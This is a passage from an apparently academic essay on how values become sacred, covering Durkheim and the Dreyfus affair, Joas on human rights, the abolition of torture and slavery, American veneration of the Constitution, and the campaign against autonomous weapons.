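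The government's position has so far outlasted the leader most closely associated with it. In November, Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran did not plan to suspend or reduce enrichment to reach a deal. The country's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not go abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015, Iran had sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia. This hardening after years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns fits both a backfire effect and ordinary strategy, since a government that expects another attack has good reason to keep its uranium.

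A smaller share of the public may now hold the programme sacred. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports that in GAMAAN's June 2026 survey, 19% preferred the official flag and 9% supported the principles of the revolution and the Supreme Leader, about three percentage points fewer than a year earlier. GAMAAN again recruited people through censorship-evasion tools, so these figures may be too low. But if people who prefer the official flag are still the most likely to hold the programme sacred, as they were in 2010, the value now depends largely on a minority that controls the state.

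## The sacredness of the human person

Historians disagree about how long people took to start treating every human being as sacred. On one account the change took more than two centuries, and on another most of it happened in the 1970s. By comparison, within about eight years of the discovery of Iran's enrichment plant, some Iranians were refusing to give up the nuclear programme for any benefit.

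### Durkheim and the Dreyfus affair

In 1894 a French military court convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army captain, of passing secrets to Germany. Evidence later pointed to another officer, Ferdinand Esterhazy, but in January 1898 a court-martial acquitted him. The novelist Émile Zola accused the army of a cover-up, and writers and professors signed a petition demanding a review of the case. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière replied that the army held France together, and that these "intellectuals" were undermining it by trusting their own judgement over that of three courts-martial. He called their individualism the great sickness of the time.

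Durkheim, who was Jewish and an active supporter of Dreyfus, answered him later that year. In his essay, translated in Lukes's *Durkheim's 'Individualism and the Intellectuals'* (1969), he distinguished two kinds of individualism. The first, which he attributed to Herbert Spencer and the economists, reduces society to production and exchange, and he had no more sympathy for it than Brunetière did. The second came from Kant, Rousseau and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. It treats the human person as sacred "in what one might call the ritual sense", so that an attack on someone's life, liberty or honour causes the horror that believers feel when somebody profanes their idol. Anyone who held this view would reject every reason of state for letting the army keep an innocent man in prison, while a utilitarian could accept it if enough people benefited.

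Holding the person sacred differs from egoism because the sacred part of a person is the humanity they share with everyone else, not their own talents or interests. An egoist has no reason to care about a stranger on Devil's Island, the penal colony where France held Dreyfus, but someone who holds the person sacred has to defend that stranger, even if they suffer for it themselves.

Durkheim also had an explanation for why this belief had developed in modern societies. As societies grow and work becomes more specialized, he argued, their members share fewer customs and beliefs, until they have almost nothing in common except being human. He thought every society needs something its members all revere, and concluded that only the human person was left. On this view, letting an injustice against one man go unpunished would weaken the last belief that held France together.

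This argument shows at most that the person would make a useful sacred object for a modern society. It does not show that the French treated the person as sacred, and the Dreyfus affair suggests that many of them preferred the nation, which people in a large society also have in common. France's highest appeal court did not clear Dreyfus until 1906.

### How violence becomes a universal claim

The German sociologist Hans Joas thought that Durkheim had noticed something real without explaining how it happened. Joas offers his own explanation in *The Sacredness of the Person*, which appeared in English in 2013. He argues that human rights result from a long process in which more and more people came to see every human being as sacred. Genealogies of Modernity's *The Sacredness of the Person* (2021) presents this as an alternative to the two familiar stories that human rights come from Christianity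 or from the Enlightenment.

Joas thinks Christianity supplied some of the motives. But Christians had lived with torture and slavery for centuries, and the churches opposed some of the eighteenth-century reformers. He also doubts that anyone becomes deeply committed to a value through argument alone. Chernilo (2015), in *The sacredness of the person*, objects that this gives up too easily on justifying human rights by reason, and leaves Joas relying on religious ideas that many readers don't share. That is a serious problem for a defence of human rights, but less so for a history of them, because people can acquire a value without a good argument for it.

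According to Joas, people acquire values through intense experiences, and in the history of human rights the most important have been experiences of violence. Witnesses to cruelty feel horror at a particular act, and sometimes, though not usually, that horror turns into a claim about what nobody may do to anyone. Madsen and Verschraegen, in *Toward a New Sociology of Human Rights?*, note that Stalin's crimes led to no such progress in human rights, and set out the three conditions that Joas thinks are necessary for it. People need a moral tradition that allows them to condemn the practice. Social changes have to make people feel responsible for distant suffering and able to affect it. Activists also need allies and an audience in more than one country.

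A value that has emerged in this way can still fade. In an interview with uni'wissen (2012), a magazine of the University of Freiburg, Joas describes a triangle of values, institutions and practices. For torture, the value is the belief that it is an outrage, the institutions include the laws against it, and the practices are what police officers and prison guards do every day. A change can start at any corner, and any corner can block it. A law against torture will have little effect if the police ignore it and nobody protests. The triangle is a useful checklist but a weak explanation, since almost any sequence of events would fit it.

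### The abolition of judicial torture

For centuries, courts in much of Europe tortured suspects to make them confess. The suspect then had to repeat the confession in court (Harvard Gazette, 2008). In 1764 Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese writer in his mid-twenties, anonymously published *On Crimes and Punishments*. He argued that torture tests a suspect's muscles and nerves rather than their honesty, so strong criminals go free and weak innocent people confess. His friend Pietro Verri later credited this one book with ending or moderating torture everywhere.

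Joas (2008), in *Punishment and Respect*, points out that Beccaria's book was a product of a change that had already begun. Beccaria's own text refers to the abolition of torture in Sweden in 1734 and in Prussia in 1740, and the French appeal courts had been restricting torture since the middle of the century.

Beccaria's argument also could not have made the ban absolute. A form of torture that reliably found the truth would have removed his main objection. Joas thinks people had also begun to see the criminal as a human being like themselves. He supports this with the way legal systems ranked crimes. Many had treated heresy, blasphemy or sacrilege as worse than killing an ordinary person, whereas Beccaria assumed that everyone naturally regards murder as the worst crime. If the worst crime is always an attack on whatever a community holds sacred, then the person had replaced God as what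 was held sacred.

This reading is plausible for the eighteenth century as a whole, but the Prussian ban is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Frederick II imposed the ban by decree and at first kept exceptions for treason and mass murder. Courts may also have needed confessions less. Judges had traditionally required a confession or two eyewitnesses to sentence someone to death, but they could increasingly impose lesser punishments on other evidence.

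The historian Lynn Hunt explains the change in feeling differently. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she begins with novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). She argues that readers who wept over a servant girl's private thoughts learned to imagine that strangers had inner lives like their own. Leebaw (2008), in *Inventing Human Rights*, mentions other new habits that Hunt thinks were part of the same change, such as listening to the opera in silence instead of walking around and chatting. Hunt also argues that people came to see the body as private and separate, so torture began to look like a violation.

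De Baets (2012), in *Does Inhumanity Breed Humanity?*, accepts the second half of this account but not the first. Readers of a novel sympathize with one character, the heroine, often at the expense of her enemies, and their sympathy fades after they close the book. Most of these novels' main characters were women, yet women were among the last to gain equal rights. The dates also fit Hunt's account poorly, because Frederick restricted torture a few months before *Pamela* appeared. In England, where Richardson wrote, the government had issued its last torture warrant a century earlier. Her account fits France better, where the public campaign against torture came after the novels. If she is right, the decisive change took only a few decades.

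Michel Foucault denied that people had become more humane. His *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens with the public torture and execution of Robert-François Damiens in 1757 for trying to kill the French king. Foucault contrasted this with a timetable for young prisoners from about eighty years later. He argued that the authorities had found they could control people better by watching and training them than by breaking their bodies, and that they applied these methods in prisons, barracks and factories.

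Joas replies that historians have found serious faults in Foucault's account, and that discipline was a clumsy first attempt to include people whom earlier societies had not seen as fully human. As late as the eighteenth century, Europeans called severely disabled newborns "monsters" and considered them something between humans and animals. His best evidence is the growing legal right to physical integrity, because it protects many people whom nobody is trying to discipline. But the two accounts are compatible. A government might stop torturing prisoners because it has come to see them as human, and still find surveillance useful.

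### Slavery

The movement against slavery fits Joas's three conditions better than the end of judicial torture does, because large numbers of ordinary people took part. Evangelical Christians in Britain and the United States drew on the teaching that how people treat "the least" among them matters to God. That teaching was very old, so Joas also needs his second condition to explain why Christians acted on it when they did. He borrows the historian Thomas Haskell's argument that people learned from world trade to think about the distant effects of their actions. An English family that bought sugar could now see itself as partly responsible for the plantation that grew it. Activists on both sides of the Atlantic then worked together to turn slavery from an ordinary business into a scandal.

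Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. If we count from the antislavery campaigns of the 1780s, the change took about a century.

Trade also helped slavery grow in the first place, as Joas recognizes. Notre Dame Law School's *Hans Joas on Slavery and Torture in a Global Perspective* (2014) lists among his questions why some of the most freedom-loving countries of the time systematized slavery before they abolished it. Abolition also did not mean that the law treated the freed people as equally sacred. In 1833 Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and gave the enslaved nothing. Madsen and Verschraegen add that Black Americans lived under racial segregation laws until the civil rights movement of the 1960s. They also argue that Joas says too little about how a moral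 belief becomes an enforceable right.

### From 1948 to the 1970s

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Joas explains the agreement using the sociologist Talcott Parsons's concept of value generalization, in which people from different traditions come to share a more abstract value without giving up their own reasons for it. The drafters included a French lawyer, a Lebanese philosopher and a Chinese philosopher, and they deliberately avoided saying what justified human rights.

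Madsen and Verschraegen are less impressed by this agreement, because the non-Western drafters they name had studied at elite Western universities and the declaration was not legally binding. Britain and France still had colonies, and the United States and the Soviet Union were beginning the Cold War, so none of these governments wanted strong international rights. In 1945 the lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht had already warned that a mere statement of principle would be easy to accept because it would have no effect.

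The drafters certainly had the atrocities of the Second World War in mind, which supports Joas's claim about violence. But De Baets notes that the massacres of Armenians in 1915 led the Allies to speak of "crimes against humanity", and that the phrase was then largely forgotten for decades. All of Joas's conditions seem to have existed by 1918. Christian morality was no weaker then, trade was worldwide and international campaigns were common. His account therefore does not easily explain why the second war led to a declaration of rights and the first did not.

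In *The Last Utopia* (2010), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that 1948 was not a turning point either, and that human rights became a cause for large numbers of people only in the 1970s. No broad movement formed around the declaration, and the anticolonial movements that followed did not turn human rights into one. In his account, human rights gained support as other political hopes failed. Dissidents in Eastern Europe knew that the state would crush a rival political programme, so they made moral demands instead. Western radicals had seen their student protests collapse, and after Vietnam many Americans welcomed Jimmy Carter's talk of human rights. As evidence, Moyn told Columbia Magazine (*Human Rights*) that the idea of international human rights was not widespread in ordinary English before the 1970s.

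Moyn also denies that the French and American declarations of the eighteenth century were forerunners of modern human rights. In *Reclaiming Human Rights*, Blackburn explains that Moyn thinks the "rights of man" helped revolutionaries build states, whereas modern human rights are a way of criticizing them. That distinction is a little too neat. The French League for Human Rights began during the Dreyfus affair to defend a man against his own government, and Durkheim was secretary of its Bordeaux branch. Madsen and Verschraegen searched Google Books and found that authors wrote about both human rights and the rights of man throughout the nineteenth century. In *When Splitters become Lumpers*, Rosenblum complains that Moyn's later book, *Not Enough*, depends on the kind of continuity he had attacked.

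Joas and Moyn are partly dating different things. A nineteenth-century abolitionist could find whipping a slave intolerable without using the phrase "human rights", so we can't date that feeling from the history of the phrase. Laws against torture are weak evidence of how many people cared. Moyn's evidence matters for the collective part of sacralization. People may have begun to affirm the value together across national borders on a large scale only in the 1970s, more than two hundred years after the first bans on torture.

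### The return of torture after 2001

Torture continued in Europe's colonies long after European courts gave it up. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government used it too. CIA interrogators waterboarded prisoners at secret sites, and in 2002 government lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure.

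The lawyers tried to get around the ban rather than repeal it, and officials kept saying that the United States did not torture. They evidently still thought openly defending torture would be damaging. But Durkheim believed that a sacred value weakens when people can violate it without punishment. President Obama ended the CIA programme in 2009, and the government never prosecuted anyone for running it.

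When Joas mentioned Guantanamo and Iraq at a dinner in the United States, his host replied that the Americans there were protecting the human rights of their own citizens. This reply presents a violation of the sacred person as a tragic trade-off between one person's body and other people's lives. Joas rejects that description of the American programme because he thinks the government was using fear to increase its own power. He accepts it for a German case from 2002, in which a Frankfurt police official had a kidnapper threatened with torture to try to save an eleven-year-old boy, who was already dead. A court convicted the official but gave him only a suspended fine, so it upheld the ban on torture while treating his dilemma as real.

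Surveys suggest that much of the public would also make exceptions to a ban on torture. In a 2008 poll across 19 nations, 57% of people wanted unequivocal rules against torture, 35% wanted an exception when innocent lives were at risk and 9% would allow it in general (*World Publics Reject Torture*). Other surveys on torture include one of more than 21,000 people summarized by Amnesty International (2021), one by Pew Research Center about suspected terrorists, and one by the International Committee of the Red Cross described in VOA Learning English's *Acceptance of Torture During War is Growing* (2016).

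| Survey | Countries | When people accepted torture | Share accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Publics Reject Torture, 2008 | 19 | To save innocent lives, or in general | 44% |
| Amnesty International, 2014 | 21 | In some cases, to protect the public | 36% |
| Pew Research Center, 2015 | 38 | To get information about possible terrorist attacks | 40% (median) |
| Red Cross, 2016 | 16 | To get important military information | 36% |

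In the Amnesty survey, 82% also said that there should be clear laws against torture. Since 36% thought that torture could be justified, at least 18% must have held both views. Support for a ban is therefore a poor measure of whether people treat it as absolute.

The differences between these surveys may come from the countries and wording, so they do not show a trend. The Red Cross found better evidence of a trend, because acceptance of torture had been 28% in 1999. But opinion has not moved in the same direction everywhere. Between 2006 and 2008, support for allowing the torture of terrorists rose from 32% to 59% in India, while support for a complete ban rose from 65% to 82% in Spain. Joas thinks a ban lasts only where citizens remember what torture was like and how their country ended it. Spain was a dictatorship until the 1970s, which fits that idea, but the polls did not test it.

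The 2008 poll asked about torture that would save innocent lives. That is a much harder test of a sacred value than the usual question about money, which none of these surveys asked. The 57% who still wanted unequivocal rules therefore gave a fairly strong answer, although some might have changed it if a specific child had been in danger. International law is stricter than public opinion. The United Nations convention of 1984 allows no exceptions to the ban, even in war. More than 170 states have joined it, although some of them torture prisoners.

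### What became sacred

The sacred person in this history is someone whom others might harm, such as a suspect, a slave or a prisoner. The prohibitions apply to whoever has power over that person. Magistrates could once order torture, and slave owners could sell children away from their parents, until reformers removed those powers. Treating the person as sacred thus restricted decision-makers without making their authority sacred.

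Durkheim came closest to revering the person who decides. He called freedom of thought the first rite of the religion of humanity, and the autonomy of reason its first dogma. But he meant everyone's right to judge for themselves, and he thought people lose none of their independence by following an expert on a subject they don't understand. He did not want citizens to defer to the authorities on moral questions that any sensible person can answer, such as whether a court may condemn a man without hearing his defence. This view gives the accused a right to a hearing and other people a right to protest if he doesn't get one, but it doesn't settle whether a human has to pass the sentence.

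## French revolutionary cults and the United States Constitution

Durkheim's sacred person was someone the authorities might wrong, but people can also hold an authority sacred. French kings claimed to rule by the will of God, and at Reims an archbishop anointed them with oil that a dove had supposedly brought from heaven. In August 1789 the Declaration of the Rights of Man placed all sovereignty in the nation instead. The United States Constitution of 1787 begins in the name of the people. Neither the nation nor the people yet had anything like a king's standing. French revolutionaries tried to create that standing in a matter of months by founding new religions, while Americans relied more on the passage of time.

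### Reason and the Supreme Being

Durkheim wrote in *The Elementary Forms* that public opinion in the first years of the Revolution turned Fatherland, Liberty and Reason into sacred things. Because these ideas were openly secular, they suited his claim that a religion needs no god. Smith (2019), in *The Sacred French Revolution*, explains that Durkheim drew on the historian Albert Mathiez, who thought the revolutionaries were developing their own religion around humanity and the nation.

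Durkheim's example of how such feelings arise was the night of 4 August 1789, when the National Assembly, which included many nobles, voted to abolish noble privileges. By his account, each member had refused this sacrifice the day before and was surprised by it the day after. He exaggerated, because peasants had been burning manor houses for weeks, which gave the nobles a practical reason to give way, and a group of deputies had planned the first speeches the previous evening. Still, the Assembly went much further than the planners had intended.

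Politicians later tried to produce this kind of enthusiasm deliberately. The deputy Louis-Marie La Revellière-Lépeaux argued that citizens had to feel liberty, equality and patriotism at collective gatherings. On 10 November 1793 the Paris city government held a Festival of Reason in Notre-Dame cathedral, with a small temple to Philosophy and a woman dressed as Liberty. Two weeks later the city government ordered the city's churches to close. According to a Los Angeles Times (1988) review of a book by the historian Mona Ozouf, the Revolution produced hundreds and perhaps thousands of festivals.

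Maximilien Robespierre, the most prominent member of the committee that governed France, thought atheism would turn ordinary people against the Revolution. In May 1794 he persuaded the national parliament to declare that the French people recognized a Supreme Being and the immortality of the soul. At a festival in Paris on 8 June he set fire to a figure of Atheism, and a statue of Wisdom appeared from inside it. Seven weeks later his opponents had him guillotined, and his religion soon disappeared. In 1801 Napoleon Bonaparte made an agreement with the pope that restored the Catholic Church's public role.

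Durkheim thought politicians could not create a religion on demand. As Smith explains, he believed a living cult had to come "from life itself", out of experiences like the night of 4 August, which festivals could then renew. This is hard to test, because the main sign of a living cult is that it lasts. The sociologist Charles Tilly complained that Durkheim's theory could not predict when social changes would happen, and called him "useless".

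The cults may also have failed for simpler reasons. Their main sponsors went to the guillotine within months, and the cults asked a mostly Catholic population to replace rites it already had for births, marriages and deaths.

### What outlived the cults

*Festivals and the French Revolution* (Ozouf, 1976) describes the festivals' place in popular life as the "history of a failure", but ends with a chapter on a "transfer of sacrality". Ozouf argues that the festivals moved sacredness from the Church and the king to rights, liberty and the fatherland, where it stayed after the ceremonies stopped. France made 14 July a national holiday in 1880, and almost every French town has a monument to the residents who died for the country in the First World War.

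Ozouf is probably right that the nation became sacred. It is less clear that the festivals caused this, because 86 years passed between Robespierre's ceremony and the national holiday. Wars, conscription and the compulsory schools of the 1880s could have made the nation sacred without the cults.

The French also did not revere any particular set of rules. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, and their drafters usually claimed to act for the nation.

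### Madison's case for veneration

Americans came to revere the constitutional rules themselves. Thomas Jefferson had proposed that a convention should meet to change a constitution, or correct breaches of it, whenever two of the three branches of government each called for one by a two-thirds vote. James Madison, writing as Publius, replied in *The Federalist 49* in February 1788, before enough states had ratified the United States Constitution for it to take effect. He agreed that the people were the only legitimate source of power and should be able to intervene on great occasions, but he objected to calling on them often.

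Madison argued that every appeal to the people would suggest that the government had some defect, and that frequent appeals would deprive it of "that veneration, which time bestows on every thing". People hold an opinion more firmly when they think many others share it, and more firmly still when it is old. A nation of philosophers could respect the laws for good reasons alone, but any other nation's government would benefit from having "the prejudices of the community on its side".

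Madison's greatest objection was that legislators would probably fill the convention and end up judging their own conduct, because they had more friends and relatives among the voters than judges or presidents did.

This is a practical case for reverence, but Madison did not think reverence would be enough. He had already concluded that written declarations could not keep each branch within its limits, and in a later paper he relied on giving officials the means and motive to resist one another. The Constitution was also too new in 1788 to be venerated for its age, so its first officials had to make it work without that advantage.

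### How Americans learned to revere a document

The Constitution requires federal and state officials to swear or affirm that they will support it. Bellah (1967), in *Civil religion in America*, interprets the inauguration, where the president takes the oath, as a ceremony in an American civil religion. By this he means a set of beliefs, symbols and rituals about the nation that exists alongside the churches. Until the Civil War, the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution were its scriptures and George Washington was its Moses. With the war, Abraham Lincoln became its martyr.

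Memorial Day, Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July give this religion a yearly calendar, and Bellah considers the public schools especially important for its rituals. Congress has since required schools that receive federal money to teach about the Constitution every September. The Supreme Court has also contributed by claiming, since 1803, the power to strike down laws that conflict with the Constitution, which gives politicians on every side a reason to argue that the Constitution supports their position.

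Bellah contrasts American civil religion with that of France, where the revolutionaries set up an anti-Christian civil religion. American leaders borrowed biblical themes and did not oppose the churches, so most people saw no conflict between civil religion and Christianity. This resembles moral piggybacking, because Americans could attach the new republic to beliefs they already held. But much of Bellah's evidence comes from presidents' speeches, which are a better guide to what leaders thought the public would welcome than to what citizens felt.

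He also dates the civil religion to the first years of the republic, which may be too early for reverence towards the Constitution. According to the LPE Project, a website about law and political economy, Aziz Rana's book *The Constitutional Bind* shows that movements against the Constitution remained strong until about fifty years ago. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, for example, publicly burned a copy in 1854 because it protected slavery. Rana connects the Constitution's eventual veneration with the country's rise as a global power. The two accounts are compatible if national ceremonies began early and agreement about the document came much later.

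### Experiments on constitutional veneration

In 1816 Jefferson complained that people treated constitutions like the ark of the covenant, "too sacred to be touched". Zink (2017) describes how he and Christopher Dawes tested whether this attitude makes Americans resist amendments. They asked online participants about proposals to strengthen collective bargaining rights and to require a legislative supermajority for tax increases. They told some participants that a proposal would change ordinary law and others that it would amend a constitution. The share opposing the bargaining proposal was 30.3% when it was presented as a change to federal law and nearly 53% when it was presented as an amendment to the United States Constitution. The effect was weaker for state constitutions.

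The researchers also tested support for real ballot measures in Michigan and California in the week before the 2012 election. Support fell when they mentioned that a measure would amend the state constitution, but not when they mentioned that it would change state law. Michigan's voters then rejected all five proposed amendments, at least three of which had led in the polls. The election result is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the same voters also rejected the one ordinary law on the ballot.

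People may oppose an amendment just because it is hard to reverse, and the original study did not measure reverence. Dawes and Zink (2021) tried to address both problems in *Is “Constitutional Veneration” an Obstacle to Constitutional Amendment?* They told participants that the proposals would not change existing policy, and asked separately about attitudes to the Constitution. In a representative sample of 822 adults, the word "amendment" raised opposition by about 10 percentage points, compared with 14 in the original study. The effect was strongest among people who had said the Constitution works well and needs no changes, and there was no clear effect among those who called it outdated.

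People who think the Constitution needs no changes would naturally oppose changing it. The researchers acknowledged this and ran another experiment in December 2020 with a seven-question measure of respect for the Constitution. They analysed 336 people who had passed an attention check. Among roughly the most respectful quarter, the amendment wording raised opposition by 27 points for collective bargaining and 21 points for the tax rule. It had little or no effect on everyone else. If that group was exactly a quarter of the sample, only about 40 people read each version, so the true effects could be much smaller.

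These experiments show that some Americans give the Constitution extra weight, but not that they hold it sacred in the psychologists' sense. Nobody offered participants a large benefit to test whether they would still refuse. In the first study, nearly half were willing to amend the Constitution for the sake of collective bargaining, even though few people would consider that issue a national emergency.

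Americans' respect for the Constitution does not seem to depend on knowing much about it. Brown and Pope (2019), in *Measuring and Manipulating Constitutional Evaluations in the States*, cite a survey in which the median American rated it 9 out of 10. Yet in 2020 only 51% of Americans could name all three branches of government. In Brown and Pope's experiment, new information changed people's views of their state constitutions but hardly affected their views of the federal one. These findings fit Durkheim's idea that a sacred object gets its standing from the group more than from its own qualities.

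Americans can approve highly of the Constitution and still be willing to replace it. *The Limits of Veneration* (Blake and Levinson, 2016) analysed a 2011 *Time* magazine poll and found that one in three Americans would support a new constitutional convention. Support varied with ideology, race, age, income, knowledge of the Constitution and approval of Congress, so people's views of the document seem to involve more than reverence.

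Voters may reject a constitutional convention for reasons other than reverence for the existing text. Bowie (2026) notes that 62% of Rhode Island's voters recently rejected a convention to revise their state constitution. Americans are less attached to state constitutions than to the federal one, so many of these voters may have distrusted whoever would have written the new text.

### When democratic rules compete with party

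Surveys have long found that nearly all Americans support democracy. *Democracy in America* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested what they would give up for it. In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans each made 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also supported an undemocratic practice, such as the governor ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. Most participants had recognized these practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier.

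An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average vote share by 11.7 percentage points, from 50.0% to 38.3%. The loss was only 3.5 points in candidate pairs with combinations of party and policy typical of real elections.

Party loyalty explains much of the difference. When candidates from opposite parties both behaved democratically, 63.1% of participants chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate held an undemocratic position, 54.8% still did. So only about 13% of those who would otherwise have supported their party's candidate switched sides.

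The penalties varied with the position:

| Undemocratic position | Loss of vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prosecuting journalists | 16.1 |
| Ignoring court rulings | 14.1 |
| Redrawing districts to gain two seats | 10.6 |
| Letting the governor rule by executive order | 10.5 |
| Letting the governor ban protests | 10.2 |

Voters punished candidates more severely for an extramarital affair or a conviction for underpaying taxes. They also objected less to ruling by executive order than to prosecuting journalists, although ruling by order transfers decisions from an elected legislature to one person.

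Graham and Svolik describe the choice with a simple model. A voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

u = −Σ αₖ(xₖ − cₖ)² − δM

Here xₖ is the policy the voter wants on issue k, cₖ is the candidate's policy on it, and αₖ is how much the voter cares about that issue. M is 1 if the candidate holds an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and δ is how much the voter minds that position. If δ is finite, attractive enough policies can make up for an undemocratic position. A voter who held democratic rules sacred would reject the undemocratic candidate before comparing policies.

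The researchers estimated that social policy carried 32.8% of the weight in voters' decisions, economic policy 27.1%, party 22.0% and democracy 18.1%. A typical voter would accept an economic policy about half the scale further from their preference to avoid an undemocratic candidate. Voters were also about half as strict with their own party's candidates. These are averages, so there could still be a minority who would never vote for an undemocratic candidate.

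The choices were hypothetical, and one state legislator with a bad idea may seem fairly harmless, but Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In 2017, on the eve of a special election for Congress in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare how support shifted among early and election-day voters in 87 precincts. Only voters in politically moderate precincts punished him, and he won 50.2% to 44.1%. Some voters may have seen the assault more as a sign of bad temper than as a threat to the free press.

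Many voters in these experiments probably faced something closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. To protect a democratic rule, they had to help elect someone whose policies, on immigration for example, they might consider immoral. They resemble the people in Skitka and Houston's experiment who cared little about a fair trial once they were sure the defendant was guilty.

The 2024 presidential election is a larger example. In December 2022 Donald Trump wrote that fraud in the 2020 election allowed for the "termination" of rules, "even those found in the Constitution". He later denied wanting to terminate the Constitution. He won, and took the oath to defend it in January 2025. Courts had rejected his claims of fraud, but most Republicans believed the 2020 election had been stolen, so many of his supporters may have thought they were defending the Constitution.

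### Honouring an authority and letting it decide

A community can honour an authority that no longer decides much. Britain's monarch opens Parliament wearing a crown and must approve every law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot distinguished the "dignified" parts of the British constitution, which people revere, from the "efficient" parts, which govern.

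Bonaparte, too, evidently needed the nation's blessing, but the nation did not decide anything. After seizing power in 1799, he asked the French to approve a new constitution, and his government announced about three million votes in favour and 1,562 against. His brother Lucien, the interior minister, had invented roughly half of the votes in favour, and the constitution had taken effect weeks before the count ended.

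In the United States, reverence for the Constitution may even help officials take decisions away from the people. Dawes and Zink suggest that if citizens are reluctant to amend the Constitution, officials can change its meaning through interpretation, executive orders or ordinary laws. In 1924, Congress proposed an amendment that would have let it regulate child labour. Too few states ratified the amendment, but in 1941 the Supreme Court decided that Congress could regulate child labour without it. Judges thus made a change that the amendment procedure had not produced, although reverence was hardly the only obstacle to the amendment and many people would welcome the result.

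Zink wrote in 2017 that attempts to amend the Constitution to end birthright citizenship might fail. In January 2025 Trump tried to restrict it by executive order rather than by amendment. Federal judges blocked the order within weeks, and their power to do so mattered more than reverence for the Constitution's text.

The power to start wars has moved from Congress to the president without a constitutional amendment. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. Presidents have since sent troops to Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, sometimes with congressional authorization short of a declaration of war and sometimes with none. Presidents still swear to uphold the Constitution when they take office.

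Public ceremonies, the survival of a text and surveys of respect are therefore weak evidence of who decides. Better evidence is how often an authority overrules other people and whether they obey. For example, a judge who had to sign every sentence that a computer system recommended, but had no time to read the cases, could keep the robe and the oath while the system made the decisions.

### How the reverence spread and lasted

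In France, the collapse of royal authority in 1789 and the shared excitement of that summer triggered sacralization. Politicians promoted the cults, each of which lasted only months. Public reverence for the nation had stronger support from the army, schools and town halls, and has lasted more than two centuries, though France took much of the nineteenth century to settle on a national holiday.

Officials, courts and schools passed American veneration of the Constitution from one generation to the next, without a comparable moment of conversion. Bellah holds that this veneration was present almost from the start, while Rana argues that it took most of two centuries to prevail. The Constitution also survived a civil war, and the seceding Southern states copied most of it into their own constitution in 1861, adding explicit protection for slavery.

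## The decision to kill: autonomous weapons and papal teaching

Americans have argued since 1787 about whether Congress or the president should decide to go to war, but before autonomous weapons they never had to specify that a human would decide whom to shoot. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Since 2012, campaigners, diplomats and church leaders have argued that a machine should never choose whom to shoot, some of them regardless of the military advantage.

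### Objecting in advance

Several non-governmental organizations met in New York in October 2012 to plan a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. The next month Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on these weapons before armies acquired them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013. Some of its organizers had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. The campaign also had a precedent for acting early, because states had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

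Most of the arguments in *Losing Humanity* were about harm. A machine would struggle to tell a frightened civilian from a soldier, it would feel no mercy, and nobody could fairly be punished for its mistakes. But the roboticist Ronald Arkin had already argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, who panic and take revenge. If he was right, concern for civilians would eventually become a reason to use autonomous weapons.

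In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they "lack morality and mortality." Better weapons would not resolve this objection. He thought a human had to make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost. Heyns asked governments to suspend development of autonomous weapons while they discussed the matter, but he did not yet demand a permanent ban.

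This is an unusual case of moralization because killing was already a moral issue rather than a matter of taste. The campaigners only had to connect rules people already held, about sparing civilians and answering for a death, to the new question of who or what chooses the target. This moral piggybacking seems to have worked without a moral shock, since there had been no famous massacre by an autonomous weapon.

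Films may have supplied some of the images instead. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, and fans of such films may differ from other people in many ways.

### The United Nations and the Red Cross

In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. A year earlier, the US Department of Defense had adopted a policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets officials decide how much judgment a situation needs. Campaigners preferred "meaningful human control", which at least suggests a minimum, though diplomats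 have never agreed on what it means.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres used much stronger language. In 2018 he called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", and he was still using the second phrase in July 2026, according to *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026). In 2025 he told the Security Council that "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions," according to a statement Stop Killer Robots made to a UN committee. This is the principle of human final authority in almost the same words, but applied only to life-and-death decisions.

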